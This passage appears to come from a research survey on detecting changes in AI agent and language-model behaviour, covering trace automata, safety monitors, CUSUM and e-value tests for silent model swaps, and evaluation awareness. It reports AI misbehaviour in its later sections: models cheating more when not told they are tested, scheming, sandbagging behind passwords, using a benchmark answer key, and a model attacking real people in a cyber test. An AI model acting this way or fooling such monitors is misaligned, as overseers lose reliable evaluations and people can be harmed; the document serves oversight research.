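The tau2-bench traces come from four language models that performed the same tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single automaton replayed the traces of all four with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the language model does.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the automaton was built from all four models' traces and so already contained nearly every transition they used. In a stricter test, which replayed one model's traces through an automaton built from another's, average fitness was 0.962 for airline support, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The models therefore used different transitions for only 1% to 4% of their actions.

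A monitor that checked only for forbidden transitions would detect very little if an operator replaced one of these models with another, or if a single model changed its policy but kept using familiar actions in familiar orders. In the earlier example, switching from careful to careless editing introduces no new transitions. It lowers the frequency of testing after an edit from 90% to 10%, which a monitor that tracked frequencies could detect from a handful of edits.

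Frequencies also change with the mix of tasks. If customers ask for more refunds, a support agent will call the refund tool more often even if its policy stays the same. To attribute a change to the agent, an investigator has to hold the tasks fixed or account for them. Some changes in behaviour also affect neither the order nor the frequency of the symbols. An agent that gives customers worse advice with the same sequence of tool calls would look unchanged unless the abstraction recorded the content of its messages.

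### States defined by experts

When the investigator knows which behaviour matters, experts can define the symbols. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety monitor whose states are lists of yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The monitor counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs and estimates their probabilities, adding a small constant to every transition experts consider possible. During a new run, it calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that chance is too low.

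For example, suppose that the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At each step, it leaves the kitchen with the stove on with probability 0.04, turns the stove off with probability 0.26, and otherwise stays where it is with the stove on. If turning the stove off ends the danger, the chance that the robot leaves first is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.26}\approx0.13 .$$

The chance of staying safe is therefore 0.87, so a monitor that required at least 0.9 would warn the robot before it did anything unsafe.

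In tests with a simulated household agent, adding such warnings to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, warnings came on average 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario.

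Facts about the present don't show how long a situation has lasted, so for a rule about time, such as "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light", ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. The countdown works like the clock of a timed automaton, except that the learner doesn't have to infer when it resets, because the expert's rule determines that.

A single state can still cover several modes of the agent. For example, the monitor would give the same estimate of 0.87 whether or not the robot had already left the stove on twice in that run. The driving tests also had too little data for the formal guarantee to apply. The number of visits it requires to each state grows with the square of a factor that reached 10 million to 100 million in those tests, and Wang and colleagues had only 30 traces per scenario. They present the driving tests as a check on whether the warnings are useful with little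 data.

ProbGuard depends heavily on the experts' choices. Cho and colleagues tested their own version of it on five of their datasets. No expert had defined the states for these datasets, so the researchers used the last action as the state. Their version predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own features. This is a harsh test, since Wang and colleagues designed ProbGuard to predict specific safety violations, not task failure in general.

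### Testing whether one step of memory is enough

All of these chains assume that the next step depends only on the current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes TraceToChain, a tool that tests this assumption before anyone relies on the chain. It represents each step by features such as the type of tool and whether the agent was retrying, and groups similar steps into states. It then fits two chains, one in which the next state depends only on the current state and another in which it also depends on the previous one, and compares their AIC scores. If the second chain has the lower (better) score despite the penalty for its extra parameters, TraceToChain rejects the first. It also rejects the first chain if the predicted distribution of times to success differs too much from the observed one.

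Tran-Truong and Le showed that the memory test was needed by simulating 15 sets of traces from a system with two steps of memory. The times to success looked normal in all 15, but the test, an AIC comparison, rejected the one-step chain every time. In 30 sets from a system with one step of memory, TraceToChain accepted the chain every time.

For the coding agent with careful and careless modes, this test would show that the simpler chain was missing something. Whether the agent tested its previous edit strongly affects the chance that it will test the next, so with enough edits the test would favour the chain with more memory. It wouldn't show that the cause is a pair of persistent modes, because a poor abstraction can produce the same result. Tran-Truong and Le say that their chain isn't meant to recover every hidden state. When the chain fails the test, they recommend dividing the traces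 into groups, changing the features or using a richer model.

They also describe a check that needs only the outcomes of repeated runs. Suppose that an agent succeeds 90% of the time in one mode and 10% in another, and that the two modes are equally common. Its overall success rate is 50%, so three independent attempts would all succeed 12.5% of the time. If the agent stays in one mode for all three, the figure is

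$$\frac{0.9^3+0.1^3}{2}=36.5\% .$$

Such an excess shows that the attempts share some hidden condition. That condition may be a mode, but Tran-Truong and Le point out that it may equally be the task's difficulty or a shared prompt.

The evidence for TraceToChain so far comes from simulated and controlled traces. On seven sets of such traces, its predictions of the share of held-out runs that would succeed within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Tran-Truong and Le leave tests on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks to later work.

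### Regimes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for regimes without reducing its text to symbols. For *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the internal state of eight language models at the end of each sentence as they reasoned through problems. They fitted a switching linear model with four regimes to a compressed version of these states. The switching model explained about 68% of the variation in the next state on held-out data, compared with about 51% for a single linear rule.

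*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan et al., 2026) compares ordinary models with versions given extra training in reasoning. The reasoning models used the equivalent of about five or six regimes and stayed in the same regime from one sentence to the next 77% to 82% of the time. At those rates, a regime lasts about four to six sentences on average. The ordinary models used about three to five regimes, and their persistence was similar in some cases and lower in others.

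Shuffling the sentences removed the advantage of the switching model over a single linear rule, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. Assigning the fitted rules to the wrong sentences also made the predictions much worse. Neither result shows that the regimes are discrete, because several linear rules fitted to one smooth nonlinear process would behave the same way. But the regimes do appear to affect the output. When Harrasse and colleagues shifted an ordinary model's activations towards the reasoning model's pattern of transitions, the ordinary model solved some difficult problems it had consistently failed.

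These studies make persistent regimes in language models more plausible, but an observer cannot repeat their measurements on a black box. The studies also concern written reasoning, and Harrasse and colleagues make no claim about agents that use tools. Some of the regimes may leave traces in the text. When another language model labelled each sentence by its stage of reasoning, different stages tended to fall in different regimes. An observer who can read an agent's reasoning could fit a hidden Markov model to such labels, but this would find the internal regimes only if the wording reflected them closely enough.

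## Can outside tests detect when a language model behind an interface has changed?

A company that serves a language model over the internet can replace or alter it at any time. This is the simplest switch for an outside tester to look for, because the tester chooses the inputs, can repeat them, and has earlier responses to compare with. The tester only has to decide whether the responses still come from the same distribution, which doesn't require learning an automaton.

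A model's name isn't enough to show whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that all nine providers they examined offered versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to check that the model being served was the one described in its safety evaluations. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Each name, even when it referred to a dated snapshot, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, which is too much variation for a tester to tell from the codes when the model changed.

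### Watching a refusal rate

Suppose a model refuses 5% of a certain kind of request, and a tester wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 15%. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. Unlike the methods that cut a recorded trace into segments, it works while the data are still arriving. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)}\right).$$

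Here $f_0(y_t)$ is the probability of the latest response at the old rate, and $f_1(y_t)$ is its probability at the new rate. A refusal adds $\ln(0.15/0.05)\approx1.10$ to the score, and a compliant response subtracts about 0.11. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long uneventful period doesn't delay a later alarm. The tester raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which is $\ln 1000\approx6.91$ in this example.

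While the old rate holds, each request lowers the sum by 0.05 on average, so the score stays near zero. At the new rate, the average step is

$$0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.05}+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.95}\approx0.0702 .$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how quickly a tester can distinguish them using data. At that rate, the score reaches the threshold after about $6.91/0.0702\approx98$ requests.

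Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. False alarms are usually measured by the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$, in this case 1,000 requests. The true average in this example is much higher than this guaranteed minimum, at over 20,000. Multiplying $\gamma$ by ten adds only about 33 requests to the delay. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the best possible delay grows in proportion to $\ln\gamma$ divided by the divergence. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits George Moustakides with the proof that CUSUM exactly minimises the worst-case average delay.

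The size of the change has a much larger effect. A rise from 5% to 7% takes about 1,800 requests to detect, even if the tester has set $f_1$ to 7%. A tester who has set $f_1$ to 15% may wait far longer, because the sum still drifts downwards when the new rate is below about 9%. Detecting a fall in refusals requires a second score.

The calculation also assumes that responses are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this kind of monitoring for refusals and other behaviour, but warns that successive interactions with a deployed model depend on one another. The two-mode agent described earlier, which refuses 5% of requests in one mode and 60% in the other, would set off the alarm without any change to the model. In the second mode, the score rises by 0.61 per request and reaches the threshold after about 11 requests, but the agent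 stays in that mode for an average of 20 requests. Starting a new conversation for each request removes this problem if the mode doesn't carry over.

### Checking without inflating false alarms

A tester who runs an ordinary significance test every day at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days, if the tests are independent. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed.

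Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea as betting. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the model is unchanged, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. In the refusal example, each refusal multiplies the money by 3 and each compliant response by 0.895. At the old rate the expected multiplier is $0.05\times3+0.95\times0.895\approx1$, so the bet is fair. If $W_t$ is the money after $t$ requests, Ville's inequality states that

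$$\Pr\left(W_t\geq\frac1\alpha\ \text{at any time}\right)\leq\alpha .$$

A tester who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check. If the refusal rate is 15% from the start, reaching 20 dollars takes about 43 requests.

The guarantee slows detection when the change comes late. After 100 requests at the old rate, the typical tester has less than a cent left and needs about 72 requests at the new rate to get back to one dollar. CUSUM avoids this by starting afresh whenever its score returns to zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *E-detectors* (2022) combines the two ideas by starting new bets over time, which controls the average run length even when the tester can't specify the distributions exactly.

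Richter and colleagues' own test doesn't need the two rates in advance. It sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, scores both responses for a behaviour such as toxicity, and trains a small neural network on past scores to choose the next bet. The user can set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models to varying degrees. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 responses, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

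### Comparing whole responses

A refusal rate reveals only changes that affect refusals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full text of responses to the same prompts. Their measure of similarity, $k(y,y')$, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the reference model and $z$ and $z'$ from the model under test, the distance between the models is

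$$\mathbb E\,k(y,y')+\mathbb E\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(y,z).$$

For example, if two responses from the same model agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different models agree at nine, the distance is $12+12-2\times 9=6$ before scaling. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two samples and recalculates it each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations were watermarking and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also usually detected a model with extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Even a narrow change can therefore detectably alter unrelated outputs, which makes cheaper tests possible.

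### Cheaper signals

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the five to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request together with other users' requests. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests in two periods, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and calculates

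$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right| .$$

On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146. The drawback is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

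*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a test that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. A model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$ and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose a small change to the model gives one of two tied tokens a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If the token had already been well ahead, the model would have chosen it every time before and after the change, and the tester would have seen no difference.

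To find border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input, because rounding and server fluctuations make near-ties behave like exact ties, which should be rare. The tester then records 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs, and each later check collects three more per input. An unbroken two-way tie gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, but five independent ties would all do so in only about one in 1,000 checks. B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the next-best black-box method needed $67 to reach 0.88.

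Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to find new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every model. Each fingerprint consists of 800 short responses, which a program converts into vectors. A permutation test compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, and e-values combine the evidence over time. In controlled tests, the first fingerprint after a change was enough to detect a different model family, model version, serving software or numerical precision. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests.

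### How many changes have testers found?

| Method | Comparison | Endpoints | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Published weights, summer 2024 | 31 | 11 endpoints |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier responses, over four months | 189 | 37 changes on 29 endpoints |
| B3IT | Earlier responses, 23 days | 53 | 8 endpoints |

The first row compares providers' Llama models with the weights Meta released, so the differences it shows may not have come from a change over time. The log-probability study checked endpoints from ten providers every hour and collected 1.7 million responses. It found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected models had openly available weights. It counted a change only if $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so most of the changes are unlikely to be random fluctuations.

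Few detected changes have been confirmed. The log-probability researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the eight B3IT detections matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to a different model. The match supports the method, but the change wasn't secret. The provider Parasail confirmed one detection by Leshin and colleagues, which occurred when it switched hardware after a machine failed. These confirmations show that the tests detect real events, but it is still unknown how many of the unexplained detections were undisclosed changes to a model.

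### What a detected change leaves open

As the Parasail case illustrates, an alarm doesn't identify the cause. New weights, a revised system prompt and different hardware can all alter the output. In one of the 37 log-probability detections, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

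The size of a statistical difference also doesn't show whether the difference matters. Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance they measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a coding benchmark. Whether a change matters also depends on what someone wants to rely on. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. One model, still available under the same name a year later, continued to favour founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The earlier audit therefore still gave the correct direction of the bias but overstated its current size.

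A test can also miss a change and raise no alarm. Richter and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. A fixed set of prompts can't show whether behaviour depends on a context that the prompts never create. Providers may also serve different configurations to different regions or accounts, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, so two testers can get different results on the same day.

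Changes that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that refuses 15% of them, and the rest to the original, the overall refusal rate rises from 5% to 6%. CUSUM then needs about 7,000 requests to detect the change, instead of 98. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect partial substitution by looking for individual responses that remain unusual for the advertised model. Harmless changes in settings tend to shift a whole batch of responses instead.

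### When the provider tries to avoid detection

All these methods are less reliable against a provider that wants to hide a change. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and a provider could answer it from the old model or from stored results. Providers can also restrict their interfaces for other reasons. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token checks impossible there.

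Testers can make their queries look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognisable patterns, but it requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which rules out models whose weights are private. Varying prompts and accounts makes monitoring more expensive. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that behavioural fingerprints can detect unintended changes but can't prove a model's identity if the provider has tuned its replacement to match the old responses on the tester's prompts. Stronger proof would require secure hardware that signs each response along with a record of the software and weights that produced it, and only the provider can install that hardware.

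## Can outside tests detect a policy that depends on context?

A language model can also behave differently across situations without any change by its provider. For example, a coding agent might run its tests carefully when a user is present and skip them when it works alone. This is a context-triggered policy shift, a change in an agent's behaviour caused by a feature of its situation that shouldn't affect the task. If testers suspect a particular feature, as they did with the official emissions test for diesel cars, they can run the same tasks with and without it and compare the results. Otherwise, they first have to find a feature to test, which is much harder.

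### Comparing two contexts

The feature that most concerns evaluators is any sign that a test is under way. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a direct measure of its effect. The tester prepares two versions of each task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and scores the same behaviour in both. If $P_T$ is the average score in the test-like contexts and $P_D$ is the average in the ordinary ones, the Evaluation Differential is

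$$\mathrm{ED}=P_T-P_D .$$

For example, if an agent breaks a rule in 2% of test-like runs and 6% of ordinary ones, the differential is $-4$ percentage points. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for cheating and none for refusals.

A single overall score can't reveal the differential, which is the gap between how often a policy shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and in ordinary ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two policies. One always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. If half the runs come from each kind of context, both policies score 50%, but the first has a differential of 100 points and the second has a differential of zero. More runs don't help unless the tester scores the two contexts separately.

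The differential affects some safety claims more than others. If a model completes a task during a test, it can do the task whatever the differential is, but a behaviour that is rare in tests may be more common in ordinary use. In one of Vishwarupe and colleagues' examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If the differential is $-20$ points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

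*The Evaluation Differential* contains no new measurements. It re-examines three published cases, and none of them includes matched results from ordinary use:

- On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark the questions came from, found the answer key and used it.
- Anthropic's interpretability researchers found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. They did not measure whether the model's behaviour also differed.
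- OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models to scheme less. Covert behaviour rose when they suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they introduced such reasoning.

The last case is the best evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour, because the researchers manipulated that awareness directly. But even when a model is unaware of being tested, the test may differ from real use in many other ways.

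A small experiment from November 2026 comes closer to measuring a differential. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added one line at the start of the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. Even without the line, the task was artificial, so it is only a rough stand-in for ordinary use. peralice also used a single environment, chose the cue most likely to have an effect, and calls the findings very tentative.

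### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of runs in each context is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs in each context |
|---|---|
| 7% and 34% | 31 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
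| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 53% and 57% | 2,420 |
| 0.2% and 0.6% | 3,900 |

An effect as large as Fable 5.2's therefore takes few runs to detect, while Fable 5.1's small drop could easily be noise. Rarer behaviour takes more runs to study, about ten times as many if both rates are ten times lower.

Testing several possible triggers also requires more runs. If a tester tries 20 cues and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and telling 2% from 6% takes about 710 runs for each cue.

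The formula assumes independent runs, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that runs from the same task may resemble one another. If each task supplies $m$ runs and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, the number of runs needed rises from 370 to about 1,040. Using the same tasks in both contexts helps, because a hard task then affects both rates. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the context may have a stronger effect on some tasks than on others.

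### What else can cause a difference

A change of context can also change the task. If a prompt says that an agent is working on copies of some files, deleting one does less harm, and a careful agent might reasonably be quicker to do it. That difference wouldn't show that the agent behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Similarly, the added line in peralice's experiment, which says that someone is measuring the agent's behaviour, may work as a reminder to behave well. An irrelevant control line of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all. A line that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the agent's awareness of being tested.

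Scoring can also introduce a difference between contexts. Vishwarupe and colleagues require that a given response to a task get the same score in either context. If a person or another language model does the scoring, the tester should therefore hide any text that reveals the context.

A model may also classify a conversation as an evaluation even when it is labelled as real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were talking to real users, then asked whether the situation was an evaluation. The models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. The direct question may itself have raised these rates, so they don't show how often the models would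 have treated the conversation as an evaluation without being asked.

Such doubts make the measured differential too small. Suppose that a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 6% when it doesn't. If it takes 40% of the "ordinary" runs for tests, the measured rate in those runs is

$$0.6\times6\%+0.4\times2\%=4.4\% .$$

The differential shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and detecting it takes about 840 runs in each context instead of 370.

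Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend asking people to sort the two kinds of context without being told which is which. Even if people can't tell them apart, the model may still detect a difference they missed. They also recommend trying several versions of ordinary use, because a result may depend on one contestable choice. If the tester can't construct any credible version of ordinary use, the differential remains undetermined.

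### Suspicion from the task and from the surroundings

A model may suspect a test because the surroundings look fake or because the task is unusual. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a way to separate these two causes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which another language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. To make the simulation more realistic, they copied the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

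They also had records of their own staff using Claude Code for real work. They summarised the tasks in those records and reran them in the simulated environment, which gave three sets of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Ordinary work | Real |
| Replayed work | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Sensitive safety research | Simulated |

Real use and replayed work differ mainly in the surroundings, so a model that can tell them apart is probably picking up on flaws in the simulation. Replayed work and the sabotage tests differ in the task. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which one was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance at telling real use from replayed work, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at telling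 the sabotage tests from real use, and they often cited the high stakes of the task. Most of the remaining suspicion therefore seems to come from the task. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself, which complicates the comparison.

Souly and colleagues consider suspicion caused by the task less damaging, because if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, the test still represents that use. This argument works only if real users set such tasks. For high-stakes research that no company yet gives to a model, there is no real use to compare with.

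AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but it notes that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection, or in response to a trigger that wasn't tested. In later tests of the newer models Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, AISI again saw no spontaneous sabotage but couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had influenced the models' behaviour.

### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

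Evaluation awareness can mean that a model can recognise a test or that it says it suspects one, and the rates of the two can differ widely. IAPS, a policy research institute, reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the newer model recognised tests more often but mentioned them less.

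Outside testers often have to rely on what a model's visible output reveals, because many interfaces hide its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) describes reading that reasoning as a primary way to detect evaluation awareness. In the sabotage tests, GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility of a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning. Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning they could read, mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases.

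More recent models much more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

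A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which outside testers can't do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic didn't report the direction or size of the effect. The awareness might have made the model more cautious in some transcripts, and less cautious in others because it thought nothing was at stake.

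An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to connect a model's suspicions with its behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

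Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of tests. A paired test, which runs the same task with and without signs of testing, could help settle this. If the newer models' advantage shrinks when those signs are removed, awareness explains part of it.

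A paired test can measure a shift in a model's policy without showing the motive behind it. Testers often take better behaviour under observation as evidence that a model is hiding its real goals. Baek and colleagues argue that the model may instead be trying to give researchers what they seem to want, which can produce the same behaviour.

### When the context is unknown

A paired test needs a suspected trigger, and a blind search for an exact trigger can take more queries than any tester could send. Testers may still hope to notice indirect signs that a model is holding something back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately from misalignment that appears everywhere, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find than expected.

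Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but could have odd behaviours that didn't affect their scores. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing the passwords.

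| Phase | Time (person-hours) | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 | Reading transcripts, varying prompts, examining internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 80 | Training the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three benign models. Calling every model benign would have scored three. The sandbaggers' poor answers generally looked like those of a less able model, while the benign models' harmless habits looked suspicious. Reading transcripts and varying prompts proved unreliable. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising, but it also produced false alarms, and outside testers can't do it.

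Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, and it requires access that black-box testers don't have.

The rules of the game are useful for other experiments. Before the contest, each sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. McNemar's test, which was used to check significance, counts only the questions whose result changes. If 15 answers become right with the password and 5 become wrong, the exact p-value is about 0.04, which passes. If 25 become right and 15 become wrong, the gain is still ten points, but the p-value is about 0.15, which fails.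 Each benign model could score at most five points lower than the model the red team made it from. These rules meant that the referee knew the right answer for every model.

The result doesn't give a general failure rate for black-box testing. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, and five of those were simpler models from a practice game, where black-box methods mostly worked. The red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident or that a model plans in its written reasoning. But the task may have been easier than a real one in another way, because training may restore the abilities of a password-locked model more readily than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. All the tests had clear correct answers, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model.

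### What hybrid and timed identification could add

The tests above compare rates of behaviour but don't estimate how long a policy shift lasts, what ends it or how many policies produce those rates. Methods for hybrid and timed systems were designed to answer such questions. The work described earlier on automata from agents' tool calls, and on switching models of their internal activity, was not designed to identify what triggers a policy shift or a clock that ends it. The case for applying these methods to context-dependent policies therefore rests mainly on their results on other systems and on the gaps in paired tests.

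One gap is persistence. A paired test usually starts each run afresh and measures the response while the trigger is present, so it can't show whether a shift outlasts its trigger. As noted earlier, an agent may keep receiving the trigger as part of its conversation history. To allow for this, the tester could compare three continuations of the same session:

1. The transcript still contains the trigger.
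2. The tester has replaced the trigger with neutral text, but the agent's later messages remain.
3. The tester has removed the whole conversation and kept only the agent's files and stored notes.

If the shift persists only in the first continuation, the agent is responding to its current input. If it also persists in the second, the agent's own later messages probably carry it forward. If it persists in the third, that would suggest the files or notes carry it. In each case, the state belongs to the whole agent, including its software and storage, and not necessarily to the language model.

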